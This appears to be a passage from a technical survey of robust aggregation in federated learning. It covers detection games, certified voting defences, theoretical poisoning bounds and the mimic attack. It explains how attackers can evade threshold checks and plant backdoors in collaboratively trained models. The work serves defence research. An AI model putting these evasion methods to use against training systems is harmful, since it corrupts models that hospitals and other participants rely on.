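| Threshold t | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates accused | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 25% | 0% | 0.25 |

No other rule can beat 0.5, because half of all updates fall between 1 and 2, where honest and malicious updates are equally common and the player can only guess.

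An attacker who draws numbers uniformly from 0 to 2, as honest participants do, reduces the advantage to 0 for every rule. An attacker who knows the threshold can make the player do worse than random guessing. If t is 1.5 and the attacker always sends 1.49, the player misses every malicious update and still accuses a quarter of the honest ones, so it is right only 37.5 per cent of the time.

The player can fail at this game without suffering harm. The perfect imitator has no more influence on the average than one more honest participant would. With t at 2, an attacker who always sends 1.99 also escapes detection every time. If it is one of ten participants and the other nine average 1, it raises the overall average to about 1.1. The squared error is about 3 per cent of the honest variance, which would count as small under a definition based on closeness. But real updates have far more than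 one entry, and an attacker can match the honest participants on the one number that the player checks while hiding a backdoor in the rest. An advantage of 0 is therefore consistent with either no harm or a dangerous model.

### The L-EUF game and learning potential

Raynal and Troncoso use another game to measure what a participant could learn without help. L-EUF stands for learning existential unforgeability, a name borrowed from games in which the player tries to forge a digital signature. In this case the player tries to produce a good model:

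1. The challenger determines ℓ*, the lowest expected loss that any model can reach on the domain D, which contains all inputs with their correct answers.
2. The player trains a model m on its own data S.
3. The challenger computes the expected loss of m on D.
4. The player wins if this loss is below ℓ* + ε.

The game serves as a definition; nobody can play it in practice, because nobody has all of D. The smaller ε is, the closer the player has to come to the best possible model to win. A model chosen at random almost never wins when ε is small, so the advantage is effectively the probability of winning.

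A participant's learning potential is its advantage when it trains on everyone's data, minus its advantage when it trains only on its own. If a small hospital would win in 20 per cent of attempts with its own scans and in 95 per cent with the scans of all hospitals, its learning potential is 0.75. A large hospital that wins in 90 per cent of attempts with its own scans has a potential of only 0.05 and little reason to join. Training on pooled data is the best case, because real participants exchange only updates and lose information when they combine them. The measure also applies to a server that trains a model on behalf of the participants. If the server's learning potential is small, it could train the model on its own data and send it to them.

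The result depends heavily on ε. If ε is very large, every participant wins alone, and if it is tiny, even the pooled data are not enough to win. Learning potential is 0 in both cases, even though collaboration may have improved everyone's model when ε is tiny. In their experiments, Raynal and Troncoso avoid this problem by comparing accuracies instead of advantages.

The game also measures average loss. A backdoor triggered by one input in a million barely changes a model's expected loss, so a participant may be very good at L-EUF and still be unable to recognise that backdoor. This matters because Raynal and Troncoso connect the two games by proving that, for aggregators that test how an update behaves, participants who judge updates well have little left to learn.

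### The robustness function

To play the R-IND game with an aggregator, the player needs the aggregator's robustness function R(θ; D), which scores the update θ. The participant accepts the update if the score is below δ. Raynal and Troncoso require that harmless updates score 0, or at least less than δ, and that participants can compute the score correctly with limited data and limited knowledge of the task.

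Ideally, the score would be the worst error that the update could cause:

R(θ; D) = max |m′(x) − y|,

where m′ is the model after it has taken in θ, and the maximum runs over all inputs x in D with their correct answers y. A small value would rule out backdoors, because a backdoor is an error on some input.

No participant can compute this maximum. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in the standard test with handwritten digits, if each pixel has 256 shades. The participant would also need the correct answer for each image, and anyone who had all the answers would not need to train a model. Early in training, the model makes large errors even if everyone is honest, so a threshold strict enough for the final rounds would reject every update. This is one reason to tighten δ as training proceeds.

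Aggregators therefore use substitutes that are easy to compute, such as an update's length or its accuracy on a test set. Most compare the update with a reference θ*. Some designers fix the reference before training, while others let participants compute it in each round from their own data or from others' updates. Raynal and Troncoso sort the scores into two classes.

A distance-based score has the form

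R(θ; D) = Δ(θ, θ*),

where Δ is a distance in the mathematical sense. It is zero between a point and itself, never negative and the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. D does not appear on the right-hand side, so the score depends only on the numbers in the update and not on what the model does with any input.

A behaviour-based score has the form

R(θ; D) = π(θ; D) − π(θ*; D),

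where π measures performance on data, for example by the error rate. The score is negative if the update does better than the reference. A participant does not have D and has to use a sample S in its place, so it obtains R(θ; S) and not R(θ; D). Distance-based scores are the more common kind in the literature, and Raynal and Troncoso found no behaviour-based aggregator with a reference fixed in advance.

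### Where existing aggregators fit

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) is the simplest case and is designed to work with secure aggregation. Each participant adds a zero-knowledge proof that its encrypted update stays within a limit, and the server can check this without learning anything else about the update. The limit may apply to the update's length or to its largest entry. Participants send changes to the current model, so an update of zero leaves the model as it is. The reference is therefore "no change", and a model with large weights is as acceptable as any other. Raynal and Troncoso instead describe the reference as a model with all weights at zero.

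Self-centred clipping works like centred clipping, except that each participant uses its own model as the reference and shortens any difference from it that is longer than δ. If a participant's own weight is 2, a neighbour sends 10 and δ is 1, the participant uses 3. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) devised the method for networks without a server in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, and later renamed it ClippedGossip. Participants never declare an update honest or malicious, so the R-IND game fits this method only if clipping counts as an accusation. The method also depends on a good threshold δ. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls the threshold a very sensitive parameter and describes He and colleagues' rule for setting it as an "oracle" rule, meaning one that uses information participants lack.

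Multi-Krum fits the distance-based class less well. Raynal and Troncoso assert that its score equals the distance from the update to some reference θ* computed from everybody's updates, but no single reference can produce the scores in the following example. Seven participants, of whom two may be malicious, send 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 and 10. The original score of Blanchard and colleagues sums the squared distances from an update to its nearest neighbours, of which there are three here. An update of 0 scores 0 + 0 + 25 = 25, an update of 10 also scores 25, and the update of 5 scores 25 + 25 + 25 = 75. A reference equally far from 0 and 10 would have to lie at 5, but that would give the update of 5 the best score, when it actually has the worst.

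Raynal and Troncoso leave out the squares, which changes the scores to 5, 5 and 15 but does not fix the problem. Adding more weights to the model does not fix it either, because the midpoint between two updates is never further from a reference than the more distant of the two. The equation holds only if each update may have its own reference, but then every non-negative score satisfies it, since any non-negative number is the distance from the update to some point. A broader class, containing every score computed from distances between updates, would include Multi-Krum. The main criticism of distance-based scores would still apply to this class. Unless every update that scores below the threshold is harmless, a strategic attacker can send a harmful one that passes.

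The two behaviour-based examples use different references. Resilient distributed support vector machine (RD-SVM) trains a model that sorts inputs into two groups. A participant tests a neighbour's model by its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), where y is the correct answer, +1 or −1, and s is the model's output. If y is +1, an output of 2 gives a loss of 0, while an output of 0.3, which has the correct sign but is closer to zero, gives a loss of 0.7. The participant rejects the neighbour's model if its average hinge loss on a test set is higher than that of the participant's own current model.

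Error-rate rejection scores an update by how much it raises the aggregated model's error rate. Fang, Cao and colleagues introduced it in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) for a server that holds a small validation dataset. The server aggregates the updates once with the update and once without it, then subtracts the second model's error rate from the first's. If the error rate is 12 per cent with the update and 10 per cent without it, the score is 0.02. The reference is the model without the update, so it differs from one update to the next, as in Multi-Krum. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows learning from new data, because the server may mistake such data for an attack.

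| Aggregator | Score R | Reference θ* | Treatment of high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Size of the update | No change to the model | Server rejects scores above δ |
| Self-centred clipping | Distance to own model | Own model | Participant shortens the difference to δ |
| Multi-Krum | Sum of squared distances to nearest updates | No single point | Server drops the f highest |
| RD-SVM | Difference in hinge loss | Own current model | Participant rejects scores above 0 |
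| Error-rate rejection | Difference in error rate | Model built without the update | Server drops the f highest |

Multi-Krum, in its common form, and error-rate rejection rank updates instead of comparing them to a fixed threshold, so they drop f updates in every round, even if all participants are honest.

Raynal and Troncoso also count the coordinate-wise and geometric medians as distance-based. But the coordinate-wise median never accepts or rejects an update as a whole. For such a rule, the distance from its output to the honest average is a more natural measure than its success in the R-IND game.

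### Who decides what counts as malicious

"Malicious" has two meanings in this framework. In the general R-IND game, an update is malicious if a malicious participant sent it. In the version Raynal and Troncoso use for their theorem on behaviour, an update is malicious if R(θ; D) is above δ, whoever sent it. In their experiments on behaviour, which follow the second meaning, all participants are honest and an update counts as malicious if it scores badly on the full dataset.

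An update can be harmful without being malicious. If an honest hospital trains on wrongly labelled scans, its update may do as much harm as an attack. Earlier work on Byzantine participants did not separate the two cases. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), for example, lists software bugs, biased local datasets and attackers as causes of Byzantine failures.

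If whether an update is malicious depends on who sent it, perfect detection is impossible whenever an honest and a malicious participant might send the same update. A keyboard user who loves a certain restaurant and one whom the restaurant pays may type the same sentences, so the server cannot tell from their updates which one was paid. If it depends on a score instead, every update has one correct classification, but somebody has to choose the score. The aggregator's own score is a poor choice, because a server that defines malicious updates as those longer than δ can measure the length exactly and win the game with an advantage of 1, even if it accepts a backdoor update within that limit.

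The standard of harm therefore has to come from outside the aggregator. The worst error over all inputs would be one such standard, but it requires agreement on the correct answers. Raynal and Troncoso concede that which influence is "undesired" is subjective and may depend on the application. This difficulty arises in practice with rare inputs. In one attack that Lycklama and colleagues tested, the attacker teaches the model to read European-style sevens as ones. If no honest participant has such sevens in its data, nobody in the system can show that the attacker's labels are wrong.

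### Whether perfect detection is a fair demand

Raynal and Troncoso judge aggregators by whether they eliminate the risk of manipulation, which means requiring an advantage of 1. There is a good case for this standard in medicine and driving. An attacker can try again in every round, and training on mobile devices typically takes at least 500 rounds. If each malicious update independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 500 passes is 99.3 per cent. A detector that catches 99 per cent of malicious updates therefore offers little protection where one accepted update is enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

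For other systems the demand is harder to defend, because advantage weights false accusations and missed attacks equally and is calculated as if half of all updates were malicious. In the game with two overlapping ranges, thresholds of 1 and 2 both give an advantage of 0.5, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to most operators if only one update in 10,000 were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered that share realistic for attackers who must break into devices. Out of 10,000 updates, a threshold of 1 would stop the malicious one but also discard about 5,000 honest ones. A threshold of 2 would discard no honest updates but would stop the malicious one only half the time.

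Even in medicine, staying out of the collaboration is risky, since a model trained on too few scans also gives wrong diagnoses. To decide whether to join, a hospital would have to compare the errors it expects attackers to cause with the errors its own model would make. An advantage in the R-IND game doesn't allow this comparison, because it cannot be converted into a number of wrong diagnoses.

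## Robustness as a guarantee about the finished model

Another kind of definition is based on the finished model's answers, because neither closeness to the honest average nor success in the R-IND game can be converted into a number of wrong diagnoses. Under this definition, any update is acceptable, however strange, as long as the answers stay right.

The usual version gives each input a certified security level, which is the largest number of malicious participants that provably cannot change the model's answer to it. Certified accuracy at f is the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and whose level is at least f, so no attack by f participants can push accuracy on the test set below it. Federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious participant, because that participant can control the whole model. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against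 Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed the first method with a certificate against arbitrary updates, and noted that nobody knew at the time whether any robust aggregator had a certified accuracy above zero.

### Voting among separate models

One method trains many models and takes a vote among their predictions. In its simplest variant, from *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the server sorts the participants into disjoint groups by hashing their user IDs, and each group trains its own model with any federated method. The server then returns the models' most common prediction for each input. A malicious participant belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote, whatever it sends and however many rounds the training takes.

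Suppose 25 groups judge a scan, and 17 models answer "benign" while 8 answer "malignant". An attacker does the most damage by turning a vote for "benign" into a vote for "malignant", which cuts the lead by two. Four attackers in four different groups can bring the vote to 13 against 12, and "benign" still wins. A fifth attacker could make it 12 against 13. The certified security level of this scan is therefore 4. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up b, the level is

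(a − b − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

For this to hold, a group without attackers must produce exactly the same model as it would in a run without an attack. The server therefore fixes the seed of its random number generator, and the groups exchange nothing. Participants can't change their user IDs after registration, so attackers can't move to another group. No higher level can be proved without further assumptions about how the groups train, because a single attacker may control its group's model.

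In practice the server sees only the votes of models that may already be corrupt, but the same reasoning applies to those votes. If the server counts 17 votes against 8 and at most four participants are malicious, at most four votes would have been different if everyone had been honest, so the answer would have been the same.

The original 2021 method draws the groups at random and lets them overlap. With 1,000 participants, 20 of them malicious, and groups of ten, about 18 per cent of all possible groups contain an attacker, so the winning answer needs a lead of more than 37 percentage points. Cao and colleagues certified 88 per cent accuracy in this setting on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, but could certify nothing once the malicious share passed about 6 per cent. Disjoint groups did better against larger attacks. With 500 such groups, averaging two participants each,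 FLCert reached 81 per cent certified accuracy when 100 of the 1,000 participants were malicious.

### The price of small groups

More groups make the vote harder to overturn, but each model then learns from fewer participants. If ten hospitals form five groups of two, a unanimous vote survives two attackers. If they form ten groups of one, it survives at least four, but the hospitals are no longer training together. Cao and colleagues found that, without attackers, accuracy falls as the number of groups rises, and a single model trained by everyone is more accurate than the vote. Training need not use more resources, since a group's model converged in under 100 rounds and the single model took about 1,000. However, the server has to store 500 models and run all of them for every answer.

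A certificate guarantees that attackers cannot change an answer, which is of little use if the answer is wrong. If only a few groups have European-style sevens in their data, the majority vote may classify such a seven as a one without any attack, and the guarantee then applies to that wrong answer.

Using small groups reduces accuracy most when participants' data differ greatly. Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, simulated 100 participants who each held examples of only two of the ten digits. A random group of about five participants will often lack several digits. CARVY-FL instead collects a trial update from every participant, uses these updates to cluster participants with similar data, and then builds each group from different clusters. With 50 training examples per participant, its certified accuracy stayed above 80 per cent with up to five malicious participants,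 compared with up to two for FLCert. Grouping similar participants together reduced accuracy to 27 per cent even without attackers, because each model had learned only two digits.

These figures overstate the guarantee for the mixed groups. Nakada and colleagues concede that an attacker may manipulate its trial update to influence which cluster it is placed in. An extreme trial update might also change how the algorithm clusters the honest participants. Several groups would then have different members and possibly different votes, but the certificate assumes that one attacker affects only one group. Assigning groups by hashing user IDs avoids this problem because the assignment doesn't depend on participants' data.

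Voting certificates are also pessimistic, since they treat a whole group as compromised as soon as one attacker joins it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves on this for ensembles whose models learn from separate parts of a dataset, using information about the individual models to calculate how well they withstand changed labels. When the models were robust, splitting the data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones, which would make the trade-off between safety and accuracy much less severe. But the method so far applies only to sufficiently wide neural networks, and it covers only changed labels, not participants that write their updates directly.

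The best figures for certified voting all come from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30 per cent used only MNIST, which the reviewers consider inherently robust. FLCert was also tested on colour photographs, phone sensor data and next-word prediction, but a certified accuracy of 81 per cent on digits should not be used to predict accuracy on medical scans.

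### Certifying a single model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids small groups by training a single model and adding noise to it. In each round, the server aggregates the updates, shortens the vector of model weights to a maximum length ρ, and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If an attack has moved the weights only slightly, the noisy copies of the attacked model resemble those of the clean model, so a clear majority stays the same.

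The noise added during training also reduces the effect of an attack over later rounds. Each later round of honest training multiplies the proven bound on the difference between the attacked and the clean model by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ρ equals σ, the factor is 0.68, and ten rounds leave 2 per cent of the original bound. With ρ = 15 and σ = 0.01, the values used in the tests of FLCert, the factor is so close to 1 that later rounds do not measurably reduce the bound. More noise improves the certificate but lowers the model's accuracy.

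CRFL's guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. All attackers must attack in the same round and train honestly afterwards, their changes to the training examples must stay below a certain size, and the loss must be convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. Neural networks do not meet the last condition, and Xie and colleagues ran their experiments with logistic regression. Cao and colleagues object that an attacker can change its own data without limit, so CRFL's certified accuracy against arbitrary attacks is zero with a single malicious participant. Xie and colleagues point out that voting requires hundreds of models. CRFL needs less computation because it protects against a much weaker attacker.

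### A limit for every protocol

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, proved that if training can go wrong by chance, an attacker can always make this more likely, whatever the training method. In their model, called (k, p)-poisoning, the attacker picks k participants before training starts, so k is the f of the other definitions. Whenever one of these participants is due to send a message, the attacker may replace the honest distribution of messages with another whose statistical distance from it is at most p. For example, it could send a message of its own choosing with probability p and an honest one otherwise. The attacker controls its participants completely when p = 1. Setting k = n gives the traditional model of poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of what everyone sends.

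The proof borrows from the study of coin-tossing protocols. In these, several parties who distrust one another exchange random messages and compute a common bit from them, and some parties try to bias the result. Collaborative learning has the same structure. The participants' data are random, the messages depend on the data, and the finished model either has some bad property or does not. The property might be an error rate above 5 per cent or a wrong answer to one particular input. Let the bit be 1 if the model has the property, and let μ be the probability of this when everyone is honest. An old result by Ben-Or and Linial on coin tossing then says that some set of f participants can raise the probability to at least

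μ^(1 − f/n).

If training fails with probability 0.1 when no participant is malicious, corrupting the best-placed fifth of participants can raise that probability to at least 0.1^0.8 ≈ 0.16.

A small protocol shows where the exponent comes from. Five parties each send 1 with probability 0.631 and 0 otherwise, and the protocol fails only if all five send 1, which happens with probability 0.631⁵ = 0.1. If one malicious party always sends 1, only the other four bits are random, and the probability of failure rises to 0.631⁴ = 0.16. No attack by a single party can do better here, so no larger bound could hold for all protocols.

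Ben-Or and Linial's attacker may need unlimited computing power. Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced it with an efficient one that uses rejection sampling. When a controlled participant has to send a message, the attacker simulates the rest of the training as if everyone were honest from then on. It repeats the simulation until a run ends in failure, and the participant then sends the message from that run. Even if the attacker uses this procedure with only probability p for each message, the failure chance rises from μ to about μ^(1 − p·f/n). For a fixed μ, the increase is on the order of p·f/n. An attacker that picks its participants at random reaches this bound on average.

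The table gives the guaranteed failure chance when the attacker has full control of its participants.

| Failure chance without attack | 5% malicious | 20% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.2% | 15.8% | 25.1% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.40% | 1.6% |

(The paper's formal theorem states a larger gain, p · (f/n) · (1 − μ). That cannot hold for every protocol, since a protocol that never fails would then start to fail under attack. The bound in the table follows from the paper's general result on biasing random processes.)

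Every message in this attack is one that an honest participant might have sent. If the honest data contain no wrong labels, the attacker uses none either, so inspecting the examples one by one would not reveal the attack. The attacker needs to see the messages sent so far and to draw realistic samples of what the other participants will send later. This is a strong assumption in a collaboration between hospitals, where those samples are private patient data. The proof also requires that the messages alone determine the finished model, so if the server uses its own random numbers, the attacker has to know them.

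The theorem also applies to FLCert, and it doesn't contradict FLCert's certificates. A certificate concerns one input and the data that participants actually hold, and it covers only votes with a sufficient lead. With other data from the same sources, the lead might have been too small or the answer wrong. The attack makes such cases more frequent. If the right answer always had a sufficient lead, μ would be zero, and the theorem would not guarantee that the attack has any effect.

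### Attackers who choose their victims during training

An attacker who breaks into devices may wait to see how training develops before choosing its next victim. Cryptographers call such an attacker adaptive, in contrast to a static one that has to choose in advance. (An adaptive attack on an aggregator is something else, namely an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.)

The difference is large for coin tossing. Some protocols withstand a static attacker that controls almost half of the parties. But Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, proved that an adaptive attacker can almost completely control the result of any n-party protocol by corrupting about √n parties, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million parties, that would be 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. A majority vote in which each party sends one random bit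 resists adaptive attackers about as well as any protocol can. With 10,000 parties, the number of ones typically varies by 50 around 5,000. If 300 parties always send 1, they raise the expected number by 150, and ones win more than 99 per cent of the time.

This result is a weaker warning about machine learning than it sounds, because the attacker can force one of the two outcomes but the protocol determines which. Suppose each of n parties sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the result is 1 only if all of them send 1, which happens about 37 per cent of the time. A single corrupt party can force a 0, but even n/2 corrupt parties cannot raise the chance of a 1 above about 61 per cent. If 1 stands for a failed model, the easy attack prevents failure. The attacker also needs unlimited computing power, and its guaranteed success rate approaches 100 per cent extremely slowly. The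 proof allows the attack to fail with probability 1/log log n, which is still about 23 per cent for a million parties, even with logarithms to base 2.

Haitner and Karidi-Heller nevertheless think their tools are useful for studying poisoning. Earlier adaptive attacks applied only to protocols where each party sends a single message, so they amounted to tampering with individual training examples. Their attack allows each party to send any number of messages, as in federated learning, where a corrupt participant takes part in many rounds.

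### False data and false updates

The theorem on (k, p)-poisoning shows how much an attacker can achieve with plausible messages. Participants who write their updates directly can also send implausible ones. Experiments have long suggested that writing updates directly does more damage than poisoning data, but it was unclear whether this was because attackers could send implausible updates or because researchers had not found the best way to poison data. In theory the two kinds of attack looked equally harmful, because earlier work had found similar guarantees for the loss on the training data.

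Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study generalisation error instead, which is the difference between the model's expected loss on new inputs and its loss on the honest participants' training data. They bound it through uniform stability, the largest change in the expected loss on any input that replacing one honest training example can cause. If one example hardly matters, the model cannot have fitted the peculiarities of its training data too closely.

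For a convex and smooth loss whose gradients are never longer than C, Boudou and colleagues proved that T rounds of gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust aggregator change this loss by at most

2γC²T · (√κ + 1/((n − f)m)),

where γ is the step length and m the number of examples each participant holds. (Their version of κ measures the variance of the honest updates only in the direction where it is largest.) The term with m is there even without attackers, and √κ is the price of tolerating them. They then studied one aggregator closely, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which averages the n − f updates that agree best. Apart from constants and the common factor γC²T, attackers add

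- f/(n − f) if they can only poison data;
- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) if they can send arbitrary updates and make up at least a third of the participants.

In a small example, three participants train a model with a single weight. The two honest participants hold data that produce the gradients 1 and −1, so the honest average is 0. The attacker sends 2. SMEA averages the two values that lie closest together, 1 and 2, and outputs 1.5. Then someone replaces one of the first participant's many examples, and that participant's gradient drops slightly below 1. The attacker notices and sends a million instead. SMEA discards this value and averages the two honest gradients, which gives almost 0. Replacing one example has shifted the output by about 1.5, and the attacker can repeat this in every round.

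A data poisoner cannot do the same, because no data in the example produce a gradient above 1 and the poisoner must fix its data before training starts, so it can't react to what it sees. It can still arrange its data so that one honest example determines the choice between two pairs of updates, but the output then shifts by hardly more than 1 per round. The difference between the two attacks grows when attackers approach half of a large group. With 1,000 participants, 498 of them malicious, arbitrary updates in the same construction shift the output by 6.6 per round, while poisoned data can shift it by at most about 2.

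Boudou and colleagues also constructed data for which the generalisation error is proportional to this instability, so the gap carries over to performance on new inputs. This is a worst-case result, and other data may show a smaller gap or none. It also requires a malicious share of at least a third, far above what is realistic for phones. Below a third, nobody has proved that arbitrary updates are worse than poisoned data by more than a constant factor. In a simulation with 15 participants, however, arbitrary updates caused a larger generalisation error than the worst poisoned data at every number of attackers from one to seven.

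If participants had to prove that they computed their updates from data they committed to before training, an attacker could only poison its data. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle let participants prove this without revealing the data. Boudou and colleagues recommend combining these proofs with robust aggregators, because a proof of correct computation does not rule out poisoned data.

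## Can honest differences be told apart from malice?

How easily a server can notice invented data depends on how much honest participants differ. Suppose three participants send the updates −1, 0 and 1, and one of them is malicious. If the malicious one sent 1, the honest average is −0.5. If it sent −1, the honest average is 0.5. Any output is wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of these cases, and an output of 0 is wrong by 0.5 in both.

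The honest updates have a variance of 0.25 in either case, and the smallest achievable squared error is also 0.25, in line with the universal bound of f/(n − 2f) = 1.

### Two explanations for the same updates

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, extended this argument from one round to the whole of training. In a version with 20 participants and a single weight w, 16 participants have the loss w²/2, which is lowest at 0, and four have the loss (w − 5)²/2, which is lowest at 5. If all 20 are honest, their average loss is lowest at w = 1. If the four invented their data, the average loss of the 16 honest participants is lowest at w = 0. The server must choose one value without knowing which case is true, and the best compromise, w = 0.5, leaves the honest participants' average loss with a gradient of length 0.5 in both cases.

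Longer training doesn't help, since the four can answer every request exactly as honest participants with such data would. Sending the data itself wouldn't help either, because the server would see four datasets that point to 5 but still couldn't tell whether they were genuine.

In general, if the variance of the honest gradients can be as large as G², no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

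(f/n) · G²/4.

Karimireddy and colleagues call this a very strong negative result, but its importance depends on the share of participants who are malicious. If one hospital in ten is malicious, the limit is G²/40. If 0.01 per cent of phones are malicious, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, the limit is G²/40,000.

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues devised, all malicious participants copy the updates of one honest participant instead of inventing their own. To choose whom to copy, they watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which these vary most, and pick a participant whose updates lie far out in that direction. Every copy is an update that an honest participant sent, so a player in the R-IND game can only guess. If the server discards exact duplicates, the attackers could disguise their copies with a little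 random noise.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with 25 participants, five of them malicious. They sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the honest participants, so each held images of only one or two digits. Krum reached 37 per cent accuracy, the coordinate-wise median 64 and the geometric median 79, while the plain mean reached 93. When all participants had the same mix of digits, every rule stayed above 90 per cent. The copies made one participant's data look typical, and the robust rules then gave too little weight to the digits the others held.

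### How heterogeneity lowers the breakdown point

Honest participants satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if the variance of their gradients never exceeds G² + B²‖∇ℓ(w)‖², the limit introduced earlier, where ℓ is the honest loss. At the best weights ∇ℓ is zero, so the variance there is at most G². B² limits how fast the variance can grow as the model moves away from those weights. In the earlier example of two participants fitting a line, the variance is w²/4, which equals the square of the average gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

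In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues proved what this condition implies for every algorithm. Let ε again be the limit that the algorithm guarantees for the excess honest loss. Suppose also that the honest loss is smooth and curves upwards with strength at least μ, which for a single weight means that its second derivative is never below μ. Then, if G is above zero, a guarantee is possible only if

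f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The breakdown point is therefore 1/(2 + B²), which equals the usual one half only when B is zero. The table applies both formulas to 20 participants. Its last column gives the middle factor of the error bound, f/(n − (2 + B²)f), when four participants are attackers.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most attackers tolerable among 20 | Middle factor with 4 attackers |
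|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 33% | 6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | 3 | no guarantee |

With four attackers, raising B² from 0 to 2 triples the unavoidable error, and at B² = 3 the error has no upper limit.

A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose one weight matters only for a rare disease. Twelve of the 20 hospitals have never seen the disease, so their loss does not depend on this weight and their gradient for it is always 0. Four hospitals report data that put the best value at 0, and another four report data that put it at 1,000. One of these groups of four is malicious, but the server cannot tell which, because the other twelve hospitals provide no information about this weight. Since the attackers could have chosen any number instead of 1,000, the error can be as large as they like.

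This case has B² = 3. Of the 16 honest hospitals, four have a gradient of h for this weight and the other 12 have 0, so the average is h/4 and the variance is 3h²/16, three times the square of the average. Attackers therefore only need to match the number of honest participants whose data are relevant to the question, rather than make up half of all participants.

Allouah and colleagues observed an early breakdown in an experiment too. Ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and up to nine attackers sent gradients with the sign reversed. Four aggregators, all strengthened by nearest-neighbour mixing, failed to converge once there were four attackers, which made more than a quarter of the participants malicious. The older theory, with its limit of one half, gave no reason to expect these failures, although four failures under one attack don't prove that every aggregator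 would fail there.

The bound's unavoidable error disappears if G is zero, and Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks come close to this. A model with enough weights can fit every honest participant's data at once, so all honest gradients shrink towards zero near the end of training, and an attacker who keeps pushing the model elsewhere stands out. When Karimireddy and colleagues widened their network, the measured B² fell. But the honest participants then agree only about the data they hold, and a network that can fit all of it may also be able to fit an attacker's false labels on inputs that none of them has, such as the European-style sevens. The paper considers only overall accuracy, not such targeted attacks.

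### Mixing and bucketing

Since the unavoidable error grows with the differences among honest updates, one remedy is to average some updates together before aggregation. In the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the updates each round, divides them into buckets of s updates and passes only the average of each bucket to the aggregator. With s = 2, the averages of buckets without attackers have about half the variance of single honest updates. With a suitable bucket size, the expected squared error of Krum and of the geometric median is on the order of the malicious fraction times the honest variance, which is the best possible order.

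The drawback of bucketing is that one attacker spoils a whole bucket. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, note that with two participants per bucket (s = 2), a rule with a breakdown point of one half may withstand only a quarter of participants being malicious. If five of 20 participants are malicious, this worst case occurs in 52 per cent of rounds, because the shuffle puts them into five different buckets and half of the ten buckets then contain an attacker.

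Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with those closest to it, is deterministic. Applied to the updates −1, 0 and 1 with f = 1, it turns −1 into −0.5, 1 into 0.5, and 0 into either value, depending on the tie-breaking rule. The median of the mixed updates is then either −0.5 or 0.5. These are the two possible honest averages, but the method provides no way to determine which is right, and choosing the wrong one gives an error of 1.

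With more participants, mixing brings most aggregators to the best possible order of error, as bucketing does, but mixing's guarantee holds in every round, while bucketing's holds only on average. Allouah and colleagues also tested bucketing in the *Fixing by Mixing* experiment with four attackers among 17 participants. The table shows the lowest accuracy, in per cent, under any of the five attacks. Without attackers, the model reached 98 per cent.

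| Aggregator | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse. In this experiment the server formed nine buckets, and four attackers could corrupt four of them. Mixing helped every rule, but the best result was still 19 points below the accuracy without attackers.

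Wang and colleagues note that mixing lowers an aggregator's proven coefficient κ only if the malicious fraction is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth.

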